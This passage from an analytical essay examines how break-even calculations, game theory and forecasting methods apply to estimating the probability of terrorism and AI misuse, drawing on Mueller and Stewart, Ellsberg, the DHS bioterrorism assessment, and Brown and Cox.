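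Mueller and Stewart define the probability of attack as the chance of an attack with the older measures in place but without the new ones. They assume that the older measures halve the original risk and that the new spending removes nine-tenths of what remains. The 45% is therefore a share of the original risk. On their definition, r should be 90%, which halves every break-even rate.

| Loss per attack | Comparable case | Break-even rate as published (rounded) | With r at 90% |
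|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Failed Times Square bombing, 2010 | 1,667 a year | 833 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year | 17 a year |
| $200 billion | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1 a year | 1 every 2.4 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in Manhattan | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 60 years |

Even the corrected figure does not justify the spending as a defence against car bombs, since nobody thinks the United States would otherwise suffer 833 of them a year. The correction matters more in the bottom row, where a reader who puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 2% a year would call the spending wasteful on the published figure and worthwhile on the corrected one. Mueller and Stewart separately argue that anyone so worried about nuclear terrorism should spend the money on preventing it.

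One can also use the equation to calculate how effective a safeguard has to be. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposal to make US citizens show a passport or similar document when returning by land from Canada or Mexico. The preferred version would cost about $360 million a year. An insurance industry model put the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how one values deaths and injuries, so the rule would have to reduce that loss by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. When they also halved and doubled the modeled risk and tried a narrower method of costing casualties, the required reduction ranged from 3.5% to 35%.

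This calculation still depends on probabilities of attack. The insurance model contains thousands of them, which its builders derive from experts' opinions twice a year, so the break-even figure is only as reliable as those opinions. LaTourrette and Willis also stress that such an analysis shows what a rule has to achieve but does not show whether it will do so.

Draft cybersecurity rules for railways and pipelines, published by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2024, show the gap between the two. The freight rail rules would cost $98.22 million a year, and TSA calculated that they would break even if they prevented one $10 billion cyberattack every 101.81 years. A loss of $10 billion is roughly equivalent to a five-day national shutdown, based on an industry estimate of over $2 billion a day. TSA concluded that the benefits of the whole package were likely to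 justify its costs, but did not say in the published analysis how often it expected such an attack.

The figure is for attacks averted, so it doesn't mean that TSA puts the chance of the attack at about 1% a year. If the rules would stop half of such attacks, they break even only if one is attempted about every 51 years. If they would stop a tenth, one must be attempted about every ten years. The decimal places in "101.81 years" come from the cost estimate, not from data about attackers.

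Even comparing a risk with the break-even point takes judgement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, defended the method as a way for agencies to make decisions when they cannot quantify everything. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied that agencies resort to it when they are too uncertain to estimate a risk, and may then be no better at judging whether the risk is above a cutoff. Officials who have gone years without a disaster tend to treat a small risk as zero, and agreement among colleagues reinforces the habit.

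Farber also warns about unlikely but large risks. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of an epidemic is 90% likely to be 0.1% and 10% likely to be 5%. The chance is very probably below the 0.4% at which the early-detection programme breaks even. But the average of the two, weighted by the analyst's confidence, is 0.59%, so the programme is worth buying. An agency that only asks whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed the cutoff would reject the programme.

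### How much one choice reveals

A single choice gives only an upper or a lower bound on the decision-maker's probability. A minister who rejects the early-detection programme because of its cost could think the chance of an epidemic is 0.39% a year or one in a billion, and one who accepts it could think the chance is 0.5% or 50%.

Several choices can narrow the bounds on the implied probability. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), the US Coast Guard required ships and ports to hire hackers to test the security of their computer systems every five years. It called the benefits of the whole rule "significant but currently unquantifiable". Testing every five years will cost about $11 million a year. The Coast Guard also considered annual tests but rejected the extra $44 million a year as prohibitive.

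The rule describes a 2017 cyberattack that cost a shipping company nearly $300 million. If every attack cost that much, the Coast Guard acted as if testing every five years would avert at least one attack every 27 years, and as if testing annually instead would avert fewer than one additional attack every seven years. These bounds are specific enough for anyone who knows the industry to dispute, but they leave a wide range open. They also apply only to attacks averted, so estimating the probability of an attack would still require knowing how often a test prevents one.

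The bounds are looser still when a company can wait, because the break-even formula treats the choice as now or never. A company that delays a safeguard for six months to see the results of a laboratory trial may believe the risk is well above break-even but expect the trial to show which safeguard works.

### Probability mixed with value

In the epidemic illustration, the $100 billion loss was simply given. If the epidemic kills 100,000 people and one ignores every other kind of damage, $100 billion comes to $1 million per death, far less than US agencies use. They work with the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. LaTourrette and Willis used $3 million and $6 million, and Farber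 gives $9 million as the figure current in 2014. The same $200 million programme, removing half the loss, then has a very different break-even probability:

| Value per death prevented | Loss from 100,000 deaths | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 billion | 0.4% a year |
| $3 million | $300 billion | 0.13% a year |
| $6 million | $600 billion | 0.07% a year |
| $9 million | $900 billion | 0.04% a year |

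An observer therefore cannot tell from a refusal alone whether someone thinks the epidemic is very unlikely or places a low value on the lives it would take. Someone who accepts the expert median of 0.3% should reject the programme in the first row and buy it in the other three.

Insurance premiums raise the same difficulty, although insurers do bet money on terrorism. Mueller and Stewart report that in 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Dividing the premium by the property's value, they infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000 a year. That assumes an attack would destroy the whole property. If the typical attack destroyed a tenth of it, the same premium would imply a chance of about one in 3,200. The US government had also agreed to help cover very large terrorism losses, which may have let insurers charge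 less than they would have without that help.

People also pay to avoid risk itself. A homeowner with a $300,000 house and a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of fire may buy insurance for $600, twice the expected loss, without overestimating the chance of fire. Someone who inferred the homeowner's estimate from the premium would wrongly conclude that it was at least one in 500. LaTourrette and Willis make a similar point about security policy: when a catastrophe would be irreversible, capping the worst possible loss may be justified even if it costs more than its expected benefit. A politician's motives can distort the inference even more. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows's observation that nobody can prove a supporter of extravagant security measures wrong, since the supporter can say that the measures worked if there is no attack and that they did not go far enough if there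 is one. An official who buys a safeguard to avoid blame is acting on a belief about how voters would react, so the purchase doesn't reveal how likely the official thinks an attack is.

Savage's framework separates beliefs from values by comparing many choices, but it assumes that a given outcome matters equally in every state of the world. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a severe epidemic at 2%, but would value a dollar half as much during one because the shops would be shut. The forecaster would pay only about one cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the epidemic comes, and someone reading that price as a probability would report 1%.

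### Ellsberg's urn

The objections so far leave open that the minister has a single probability that is merely hard to observe. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability fits. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals. A person draws one ball and chooses first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D:

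| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| B | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| C | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| D | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A, because they know that a third of the balls are red, while there might be no black ones. Many of the same people choose D, because they know that two-thirds of the balls are black or yellow. Yet preferring A to B implies that black is less likely than red, and preferring D to C implies that it is more likely. The two choices also break the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so the principle requires people to ignore yellow in both choices. Without yellow, A is the same bet as C, and B is the same bet as D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

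Ellsberg put such choices to colleagues informally, and some who knew the theory well kept their answers after seeing the conflict. Later laboratory experiments found the same pattern in many people. They would rather bet on a known proportion than an unknown one, and they don't seem confused about the arithmetic. Their choices are consistent with considering every possible number of black balls and judging each bet by its worst case.

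Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied the same year with an argument based on a coin toss. Suppose the person plays A if the coin lands heads and D if it lands tails. Whatever colour the ball is, exactly one of those bets pays, so the person has a 50% chance of $100. The same is true if the person plays B on heads and C on tails. The two packages are therefore the same gamble, but somebody who prefers A to B and D to C apparently ought to prefer the first.

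The weak point of Raiffa's reply is the word "apparently". The coin removes the uncertainty that the person disliked, since the proportion of black balls no longer affects the chance of winning. Someone can therefore prefer A and D when the bets are offered separately and still be indifferent between the packages. Raiffa's argument works only for people who already agree that someone who prefers each bet in a package should also prefer the package, and Ellsberg's subjects had rejected something close to that principle.

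Misuse of AI resembles the black and yellow balls more than the red ones. An official who chooses between safeguards the way Ellsberg's subjects chose between bets has no single probability of attack that others could infer from those choices. The official still has beliefs and acts consistently with them, just as Ellsberg's subjects bet knowing that the number of black balls was between zero and 60.

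### Evidence, duties and laws

Suppose an AI company rejects a safeguard, and an economist calculates that the company acted as if the yearly chance of an attack were below 0.4%. That figure is evidence about the company but not about attackers, because the company could have made the same decision after reading 500 intelligence reports or none. If the company then cited "below 0.4%" as its risk estimate to defend the decision, its reasoning would be circular.

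The break-even argument is therefore a reply to critics who say that misuse probabilities have no definite meaning, but not to those who say that no evidence supports them.

Some decisions do not imply even a bound on a probability. A hospital may encrypt patients' records because the law requires it, and its managers may have no opinion about the chance of a theft. A company's staff may refuse to let their model explain how to make a nerve agent because they think it wrong to help with murder, and they would refuse whether one user in 1,000 or one in a billion meant harm. To attribute a probability to them, one would have to invent a benefit large enough to make them allow the explanation, and there might be no such benefit.

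Even with such duties, however, some of these decisions still depend on probabilities. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions doesn't settle how many engineers the company should assign to the nerve-agent filter or how many harmless chemistry questions it should tolerate blocking. If a decision would change were the probability 1,000 times higher or lower, it depends on a view about the probability, even if nobody has written one down. Otherwise, saying that the decision implies a probability doesn't help explain it.

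### Consistency between decisions

Defenders of numbers have a good reply to several of these objections, which is that comparing implied probabilities can expose inconsistent decisions even if the probabilities are not evidence about attackers. Suppose a company rejects a $200 million safeguard that would remove half of the risk of a $100 billion attack, and in the same year pays $50 million for one that removes 5% of the same risk. The rejection implies that the annual probability of the attack is below 0.4%, while the purchase implies that it is above 1%. If the company based both decisions on cost, at least one was a mistake.

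The company could have found the mistake without any probability, though. The rejected safeguard costs $4 million per percentage point of risk removed, and the other costs $10 million. Both protect against the same attack, so its probability and the loss it would cause affect them equally and don't change which is better value. Probabilities become hard to avoid when a company has to divide its budget between different dangers, such as extortion emails and engineered viruses. The value of removing a percentage point of risk differs between them and depends on how likely each attack is.

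Leaving the probability unstated in such a case doesn't stop it from affecting the result. Mueller and Stewart describe a scale that the US Department of Homeland Security often used to rate potential targets. Officials gave each target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of attack would therefore rank above one with 55 that terrorists were certain to attack. Multiplying likelihood by consequences would have put the first target at zero. The officials didn't state a probability in percent, but by adding the scores they still decided how much likelihood should count.

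### The claim that survives

Not every decision implies a probability. If the people making a decision weigh the consequences and would decide differently at a sufficiently different probability of misuse, their decision implies a bound on that probability. The bound depends on how much harm they think an attack would do, how well they think a safeguard would work, and how averse they are to risk. They may also hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

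That narrower claim still poses some difficulty for a critic who calls the experts' 0.3% meaningless and opposes the early-detection programme as a waste of money. If the critic accepts that the programme would halve the losses, values lives at $9 million each and is no keener on gambling than most people, opposing it amounts to treating the annual chance of the epidemic as below about one in 2,250. A quarter of the forecasters in the follow-up survey put the chance well below that, at 0.005% or less. The critic may also have good reasons to doubt that the programme would work. But "nobody can know the probability" is no better a reason to save the $200 million than to spend it.

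## Attackers who respond to defences and to the estimate itself

Some critics think that misuse probabilities would mislead even if analysts had far better records of past attacks. Unlike a pump, attackers look for weak points and may change their plans after noticing a new safeguard or reading a risk estimate. US risk analysts argued about this problem between 2008 and 2011 when assessing bioterrorism risk, and most of their arguments apply equally to AI misuse.

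### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk that terrorists would use them, with a method adapted from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains that DHS laid out an attack as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. Five of the tree's 17 stages were chances for the defenders to detect or stop the attack. The attackers decided the other 12, such as how often to attack, what kind of target to choose and which agent to use. Experts supplied probabilities for every stage, so the model treated a terrorist's choice of target as a chance event.

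A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". If an expert puts the chance of terrorists choosing anthrax at 20%, the figure stays at 20% even after the government stockpiles a vaccine, unless someone asks the expert again. If analysts instead calculate the probability from what the terrorists want and can do, the result will change once a vaccine makes anthrax less deadly.

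The committee considered probability theory suited to the task and recommended models of terrorists' decisions in addition to event trees. It also criticised DHS for rescaling the 28 average risks to add up to 1, which let officials see that one agent was riskier than another, but not how large either risk was. Many of its other complaints were about mathematical mistakes and needless complexity.

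DHS nevertheless saw the review as close to a rejection of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. In attachments to its reply, DHS (2008) reported a poll of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that the method was useful for terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using it alone and wanted to supplement it. The specialists did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so they were defending the method in general, and the committee had not recommended abandoning it.

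### Conditioning on present knowledge

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, expanded the DHS defence into an article. They used a common formula:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds if attempted × loss if it succeeds

They acknowledged that the first factor is the hardest to estimate and treated it as a degree of belief. They thought experts who cannot give an absolute probability can often still compare two attacks. For instance, experts might judge an attack with radioactive material from a hospital more likely than one with a home-made nuclear bomb, because it is technically easier.

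Ezell and colleagues replied to the objection that terrorists adapt by saying that analysts should estimate probabilities given present defences and the terrorists' present aims and abilities, then estimate them again when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between doing this for terrorists and doing it for earthquakes or machines, because every probability depends on what somebody knows at the time.

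This is right as a claim about degrees of belief. A seismologist's estimate also changes after a new survey of a fault. But Ezell and colleagues conceded that, in practice, analysts can hardly ever tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. They therefore advised showing officials the old estimate alongside the new one. The problem is worse for an official deciding whether to buy the defence, because the terrorists have not yet had anything to react to.

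### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the difference is fundamental after all. (Brown had helped write one of the alternative models in the National Research Council's review.) In their first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker reads the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they look unlikely to work, and carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore do not happen, whatever order the experts choose.

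In another example, the attacker has little idea which attack would work and tries whichever one the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking comes true because the attacker follows it, so a random ranking would be just as accurate.

Brown and Cox also argue that the "probability that it succeeds if attempted" depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An attacker who acts as soon as the chance reaches 50% will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who holds out for 90% will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an expert choosing a rate for the formula would also have to judge how patient the attacker is.

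### An attacker who does research first

Unlike the first two examples, Brown and Cox's main example doesn't require the attacker to see the experts' results. An attacker who cares only about succeeding has two plans and the resources for only one. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000.

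Plan B looks better, so in a conventional analysis the attacker has a 100% chance of choosing it and the defender should protect against it alone. But the attacker may be able to find out first whether plan B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which works 30% of the time. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (60% of 900,000). Protecting lightly against both saves an expected 576,000, made up of 480,000 from attacks with B (60% of 800,000) and 96,000 from attacks with A (40% × 30% × 800,000).

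Brown and Cox list three pairs of attack probabilities, depending on what the attacker can research. They calculate the lives saved only for research on B, but the other figures in the table follow from the same assumptions.

| What the attacker can research | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected lives saved by defending only B | Expected lives saved by defending both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
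| Neither plan | 0% | 100% | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Plan B | 40% | 60% | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Both plans (choosing A if both would work) | 30% | 42% | 378,000 | 576,000 |

If a defender does not know which row applies, the probabilities compatible with what the analyst knows form an uncertainty set. For plan A, the set contains 0%, 30% and 40%. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result across the set is least bad.

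The example shows that ignoring what an attacker may learn is a mistake. But it does not rule out using probabilities, since Brown and Cox themselves use them to work out that splitting the defences is better. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker can research plan B could put a probability on that too. If the only alternative is no research, defending both plans is better when the chance of research is above 62.5%. The defender might find even that hard to judge, but it is a much narrower question than how likely each attack is.

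In Brown and Cox's example, letting the attacker research both plans makes an attack less likely but increases the expected number of deaths. There is a 28% chance that neither plan would work and no attack takes place, but every attack that does take place succeeds. Without any defences, the expected toll is 720,000 deaths, compared with 600,000 if the attacker had gambled on plan B. These numbers don't support Brown and Cox's conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans.

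### Elite and ordinary attackers

A defender with plenty of data can make a similar mistake. In another invented example, Brown and Cox give the defender records of more than 2,000 attacks. Plan A has succeeded 46% of the time and plan B 11%, so the defender decides to strengthen the defences against A. Unlike the defender, the attackers know that some of them are highly trained and others are not.

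| | Plan A: successes / attempts | Plan B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B works better for both groups. It looks worse overall only because elite attackers nearly always used A and ordinary attackers nearly always used B, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If better defences against A push everyone towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. If every attacker switched to B and each group kept its success rate for that plan, the overall rate would rise from 29% to 49%. A defender who looked only at the bottom row would expect it to fall to 11%.

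This is a strong objection to using a past success rate to predict what a new defence will do. But Brown and Cox make a similar assumption in their own prediction when they apply the success rate from 11 elite attacks to hundreds of attackers who have not yet tried plan B. Perhaps those 11 attackers used B because they had found unusually easy targets, in which case the others would do worse. The attackers must also have had some reason, such as cost, for using plan A so often when B succeeded more. Without knowing that reason, neither side can predict how many would switch to B.

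Anyone who judges an AI safeguard by its record could make the same mistake. If a company finds that few people who ask its chatbot for help with malicious code go on to break into anything, the reason may be that skilled hackers use other tools. The low success rate would then describe the chatbot's current users and give little idea of what would happen if skilled hackers started using it.

### What analysts can know about attackers' knowledge

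Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They also complained that Brown and Cox gave "simple toy examples" without proof that the recommended methods would work on real problems.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. A counterexample does refute the claim that the formula always gives good advice, but it does not show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice, or whether robust optimisation would do better with thousands of possible targets.

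Their answer about intelligence was that analysts cannot take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts. This confuses the attacker's probability with the defender's. Once the attacker in the two-plan example has done the research, the attacker's probability that plan B will work is either 0% or 100%. The defender cannot know which, but can still say there is a 60% chance that it is 100%. In the same way, a card player who can't see an opponent's hand can work out how likely it is to contain an ace. The analyst does need to know roughly what there is to find out, as the card player knows what is in the deck, and lacks that knowledge when attackers discover a method that no analyst has thought of.

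Ezell and Collins also pointed to a crisis-warning system funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The system had to reach 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that a naive model could come close to those standards largely by predicting that existing conditions would continue. Such a model does well because most countries at peace stay at peace, but it misses every new war. A misuse forecaster who predicted "no AI-enabled epidemic" every year could have an excellent record for the same reason.

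### Deriving probabilities from attackers' aims

Game theorists had already argued about whether a player may assign probabilities to an opponent's moves. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explored what would follow if players treated their opponents' behaviour like any other uncertain event, forming beliefs about it from whatever evidence they had and then choosing their own best move. Game theory's usual "solution concepts", which define how rational players should act against each other, would no longer be central. Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this approach discards the valuable information that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

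In a simple game, a guard can protect either a vault holding $3 million or one holding $1 million, but not both. A thief can try to rob only one, and gets nothing if the guard is there. If the guard always protects the $3 million vault, the thief will learn to rob the other, so both do best to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the guard protects the $3 million vault 75% of the time, the thief tries to rob it only 25% of the time, and the expected loss is $750,000.

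Now suppose the guard has seen from experience that thieves go for the large vault 80% of the time. A guard who follows Kadane and Larkey will always protect that vault, which reduces the expected loss to $200,000. The equilibrium strategy would still lose an average of $750,000 against these thieves. But if the thieves notice that the guard never moves, they will rob the small vault every time and take $1 million. The guard's experience is useful only while the thieves behave as they did before, and Harsanyi's approach protects the guard if they stop. Both approaches use a probability for the thief's choice. They differ in whether it comes from evidence about thieves or from reasoning about what a rational thief would do.

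Harsanyi's approach needs a further assumption when players do not know each other's aims. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* explains that his solution for such games requires the players' beliefs about each other to fit together, as if everyone knew what proportion of players were of each type. An AI company does not know what proportion of its would-be attackers want money, revenge or mass death, and the attackers have no reason to share its guesses.

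The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* suggests three ways to include attackers' aims in the bioterrorism assessment. One keeps the event tree but has the terrorists take whichever branch leads to the most expected damage. Another works in three steps: the government invests in defences, the terrorists see them and choose the most damaging attack still open to them, and the government uses those defences to limit the damage. The third is a game-theoretic model. The report argues that it is safe to assume terrorists want to do as much damage as possible, because a government that prepares for this will suffer less if they want something else. That argument supports using the assumption to choose defences, but it gives little reason to believe the resulting attack probabilities, since a group that wants publicity may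 choose quite different attacks from one that wants deaths.

Analysts can also include their uncertainty about an attacker's aims in the model. Levine (2012), in *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks*, derives the probability of each attack from uncertainty about how the attacker weighs one goal against another. In an invented example, attack X scores 10 for publicity and 2 for the attacker's chance of escape, while attack Y scores 4 and 6. An attacker who gives publicity more than 40% of the weight will prefer X. If the analyst thinks every weight from 0% to 100% is equally likely, X has a 60% chance of being chosen. If a new defence cuts X's publicity score to 7, the attacker must give publicity more than 57% of the weight to prefer X, so its chance falls to 43%. Y's chance rises from 40% to 57%, and the analyst can calculate this shift without asking the experts again.

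Analysts who take this approach, now known as adversarial risk analysis, have answered the committee's complaint by making the attack probability an output that changes with the defences. But they still have to guess the scores and the range of weights. And a model like Levine's estimates which attack an attacker will choose, but not how many people will want to attack. That number is the weakest input in Righetti's model of the lone attacker.

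### Hard to estimate or undefined

In most of these examples, the probability is hard to estimate. When an estimate is self-defeating, there may be no correct figure at all.

Suppose a health ministry will fund an early-detection programme only if the official forecast puts the chance of an epidemic at 1.5% a year or more. The chance is 2% without the programme and 0.5% with it. If the forecasters publish any figure of 1.5% or more, the ministry funds the programme and the chance falls to 0.5%. If they publish a lower figure, the chance stays at 2%, so no single figure they could publish would be true.

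The problem comes from the sudden jump in the ministry's response. If funding instead rose gradually, so that each percentage point in the forecast reduced the chance by one point from 2%, a forecast of 1% would be correct. In general, when the chance of the event changes smoothly with the published figure, at least one figure will be correct once published. A single attacker or a ministry with a strict cutoff can produce a jump, but many attackers who react at different points will produce something closer to a smooth curve.

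Even with a jump, the forecasters can publish two figures, 2% without the programme and 0.5% with it. Both are true, and they are what the ministry needs to decide. An analyst who knows how the attacker in Brown and Cox's first example uses the ranking can also predict the third attack correctly, as long as the attacker doesn't see the prediction. So a probability is undefined only when somebody wants to publish one unconditional figure to people who will react abruptly to it.

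The ministry's forecast would also be self-defeating if the epidemic were natural rather than deliberate and the programme made it less likely to spread. Brown and Cox are right that a natural hazard does not respond to a risk estimate, but people do, and the losses depend partly on what people do.

The more detailed an estimate is, the more an attacker can gain from it. Righetti's figure of 0.15% a year is almost useless to someone planning to start an epidemic, because it does not identify which laboratory supplier is careless or which AI model is easiest to trick. A published ranking of suppliers by how badly they check their customers would be far more useful. Estimates of an attack's chance of success fall somewhere in between, since they might discourage people or, as Righetti's AI scenario assumes, encourage them.

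Officials can keep a detailed ranking secret. DHS left all quantitative results out of a briefing on its 2006 assessment because the topic was sensitive. Defences are much harder to hide. The National Academies' reviewers assumed that terrorists would see any large investment in biodefence, and anyone with an account can find out what a chatbot refuses to do by asking it. Attackers can therefore respond to a safeguard without seeing the estimate behind it.

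### Gangs, lone attackers and states

An insurer covering ransomware does not need to know which firm a gang will attack next. Woo, who worked for a company that models catastrophes for insurers, makes the same point about terrorism in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* by comparing it with earthquakes. Analysts can estimate the yearly chance that earthquake losses in California will exceed a given amount, even though nobody can predict the date of the next large earthquake. Woo also notes that the comparison is imperfect because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, seek out the easiest targets.

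Having many attackers makes the yearly number of attacks easier to predict only if they decide independently. If each of 1,000 gangs has a 10% chance of attacking a hospital this year, and none influences the others, the expected total is 100 attacks, and the actual total will usually be between 80 and 120. But gangs learn of the same software flaws and can use the same new AI models. Suppose these shared conditions put every gang's chance at 5% in half of all years and 15% in the other half. The average is still 100 attacks, but a typical year has about 50 or about 150, so the insurer's estimate can be correct on average and still be off by about 50 in most years.

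Overall rates are also more stable than rates for particular victims. A gang that finds hospitals well protected may turn to schools, which makes last year's figures wrong for both while the total hardly changes. For the same reason, Righetti's estimate for lone attackers is more robust than it first appears. It covers an epidemic from any virus such a person might make, so unlike an estimate for a single virus, it still includes an attacker who switches viruses because of a new safeguard. How many people will want to attack remains uncertain under either kind of estimate, and there are too few past attempts to show what affects that number.

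Some attackers are patient enough to wait until the defenders relax. Woo offers a simple model of this for terrorist attacks that cause more than $1 billion in losses or 500 deaths. While security is lax, successful attacks happen at a rate of U a year. Each one leads to a period of tight security, during which none succeeds, and tight security lapses at a rate of V a year. The long-run rate of successful attacks is

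UV / (U + V)

If an attack takes two years on average to succeed under lax security (U = 0.5), and security then stays tight for four years (V = 0.25), there is one successful attack every six years. Keeping security tight for eight years reduces that to one every ten. So attacks can have a definite long-run rate even when attackers time them, provided that U and V stay the same. But observing even a few of these six-year cycles would take decades, and AI systems that help attackers would change U long before then.

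Strategic reasoning is most useful, and statistics least useful, when the attacker is a state programme. The decision-makers are few, they usually have advisers who think about how rivals will respond, and their past behaviour gives some evidence of their aims. But a state may have done research that its rivals don't know about, like the attacker with two plans, and its spies may obtain even a secret estimate. An analyst can reasonably work out how a government would respond to a particular defence if it wanted a biological weapon mainly to deter an invasion, and then do the same for other motives. To combine the answers into one yearly probability, the analyst needs a weight for each motive, but there is no large population of similar governments from which to estimate the weights.

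### Moving to another AI model

A safeguard on one AI model may lead attackers to switch to another. In Righetti's AI scenario, AI raises the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. If one company's filter blocked all such help, but the best model without a filter still raised the rate to 8%, the filter would remove only three of the ten percentage points that AI added for graduates willing to switch.

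The result of a break-even calculation can reverse if attackers switch to other models. The $200 million filter in the earlier illustration would save an expected $600 million a year if nobody switched. If switching cancelled 70% of that benefit, the filter would save $180 million, less than it costs.

Some attackers won't try another model after one refuses to help them. Righetti assumes that most lone attackers give up within a few months anyway, so an obstacle that delays them by several weeks could stop many of them. An extortion gang has more reason to keep trying other models, and a state may be able to build its own.

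A company cannot measure the benefit of a safeguard by counting misuse of its own model, because attackers can switch to another one. The count may fall to almost nothing while the same people carry out the same attacks with a competitor's model. To estimate the risk its model adds, the company has to compare the risk if it releases the model with the risk if it doesn't, accounting for what else attackers could use in each case.

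The comparison also depends on what other companies do. If two models are equally helpful to attackers and anyone can use either, a filter on one does nothing against an attacker willing to switch, while filters on both remove all the help. Each company might correctly calculate that its own filter is useless as long as the other has none, but a regulator who considered both models together would find the two filters well worth having.

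## Events without precedent and forecasts that are hard to check

Even if attackers never reacted to safeguards or forecasts, analysts would have little evidence for estimating the probability of the worst attacks. Nobody has yet started an epidemic with AI's help, so there are no past cases to count, and a year without one would not show whether the forecast for that year was sound. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use difficulties like these to argue generally against basing policy on such probabilities. They were writing about the chance that AI causes human extinction. Deliberate misuse also includes smaller incidents that people can observe and steps that they can test, so some of the premises may not apply to it.

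### Counting, deducing and judging

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: count similar past events, deduce the number from a theory, or appeal to the forecaster's judgement.

To estimate an event's probability from past frequencies, an analyst needs a reference class, the set of past cases to count. A car insurer can use other drivers in the same city, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of past data might change the estimate by 20%. Reference classes are harder to choose in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro had no exact precedent in 2015 but could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions and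 the industrial revolution as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither provides any information about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent AI, though they concede that this case differs from other events only in degree.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe will hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern AI.

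Without precedents, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament held in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The middle half of the experts' forecasts still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from nearly zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions would not show who is good at estimating very small probabilities, which makes it hard for a government to decide whose forecasts to use.

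### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

People who run forecasting tournaments grade forecasters with scoring rules, formulas that compare each stated probability with what happened. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

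Both scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster for exaggerating a rare risk. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen. Their logarithmic scores are −0.010 and −0.001, and a perfect score is zero. The first forecaster's estimate was ten times higher, but their score is less than a hundredth of a point worse.

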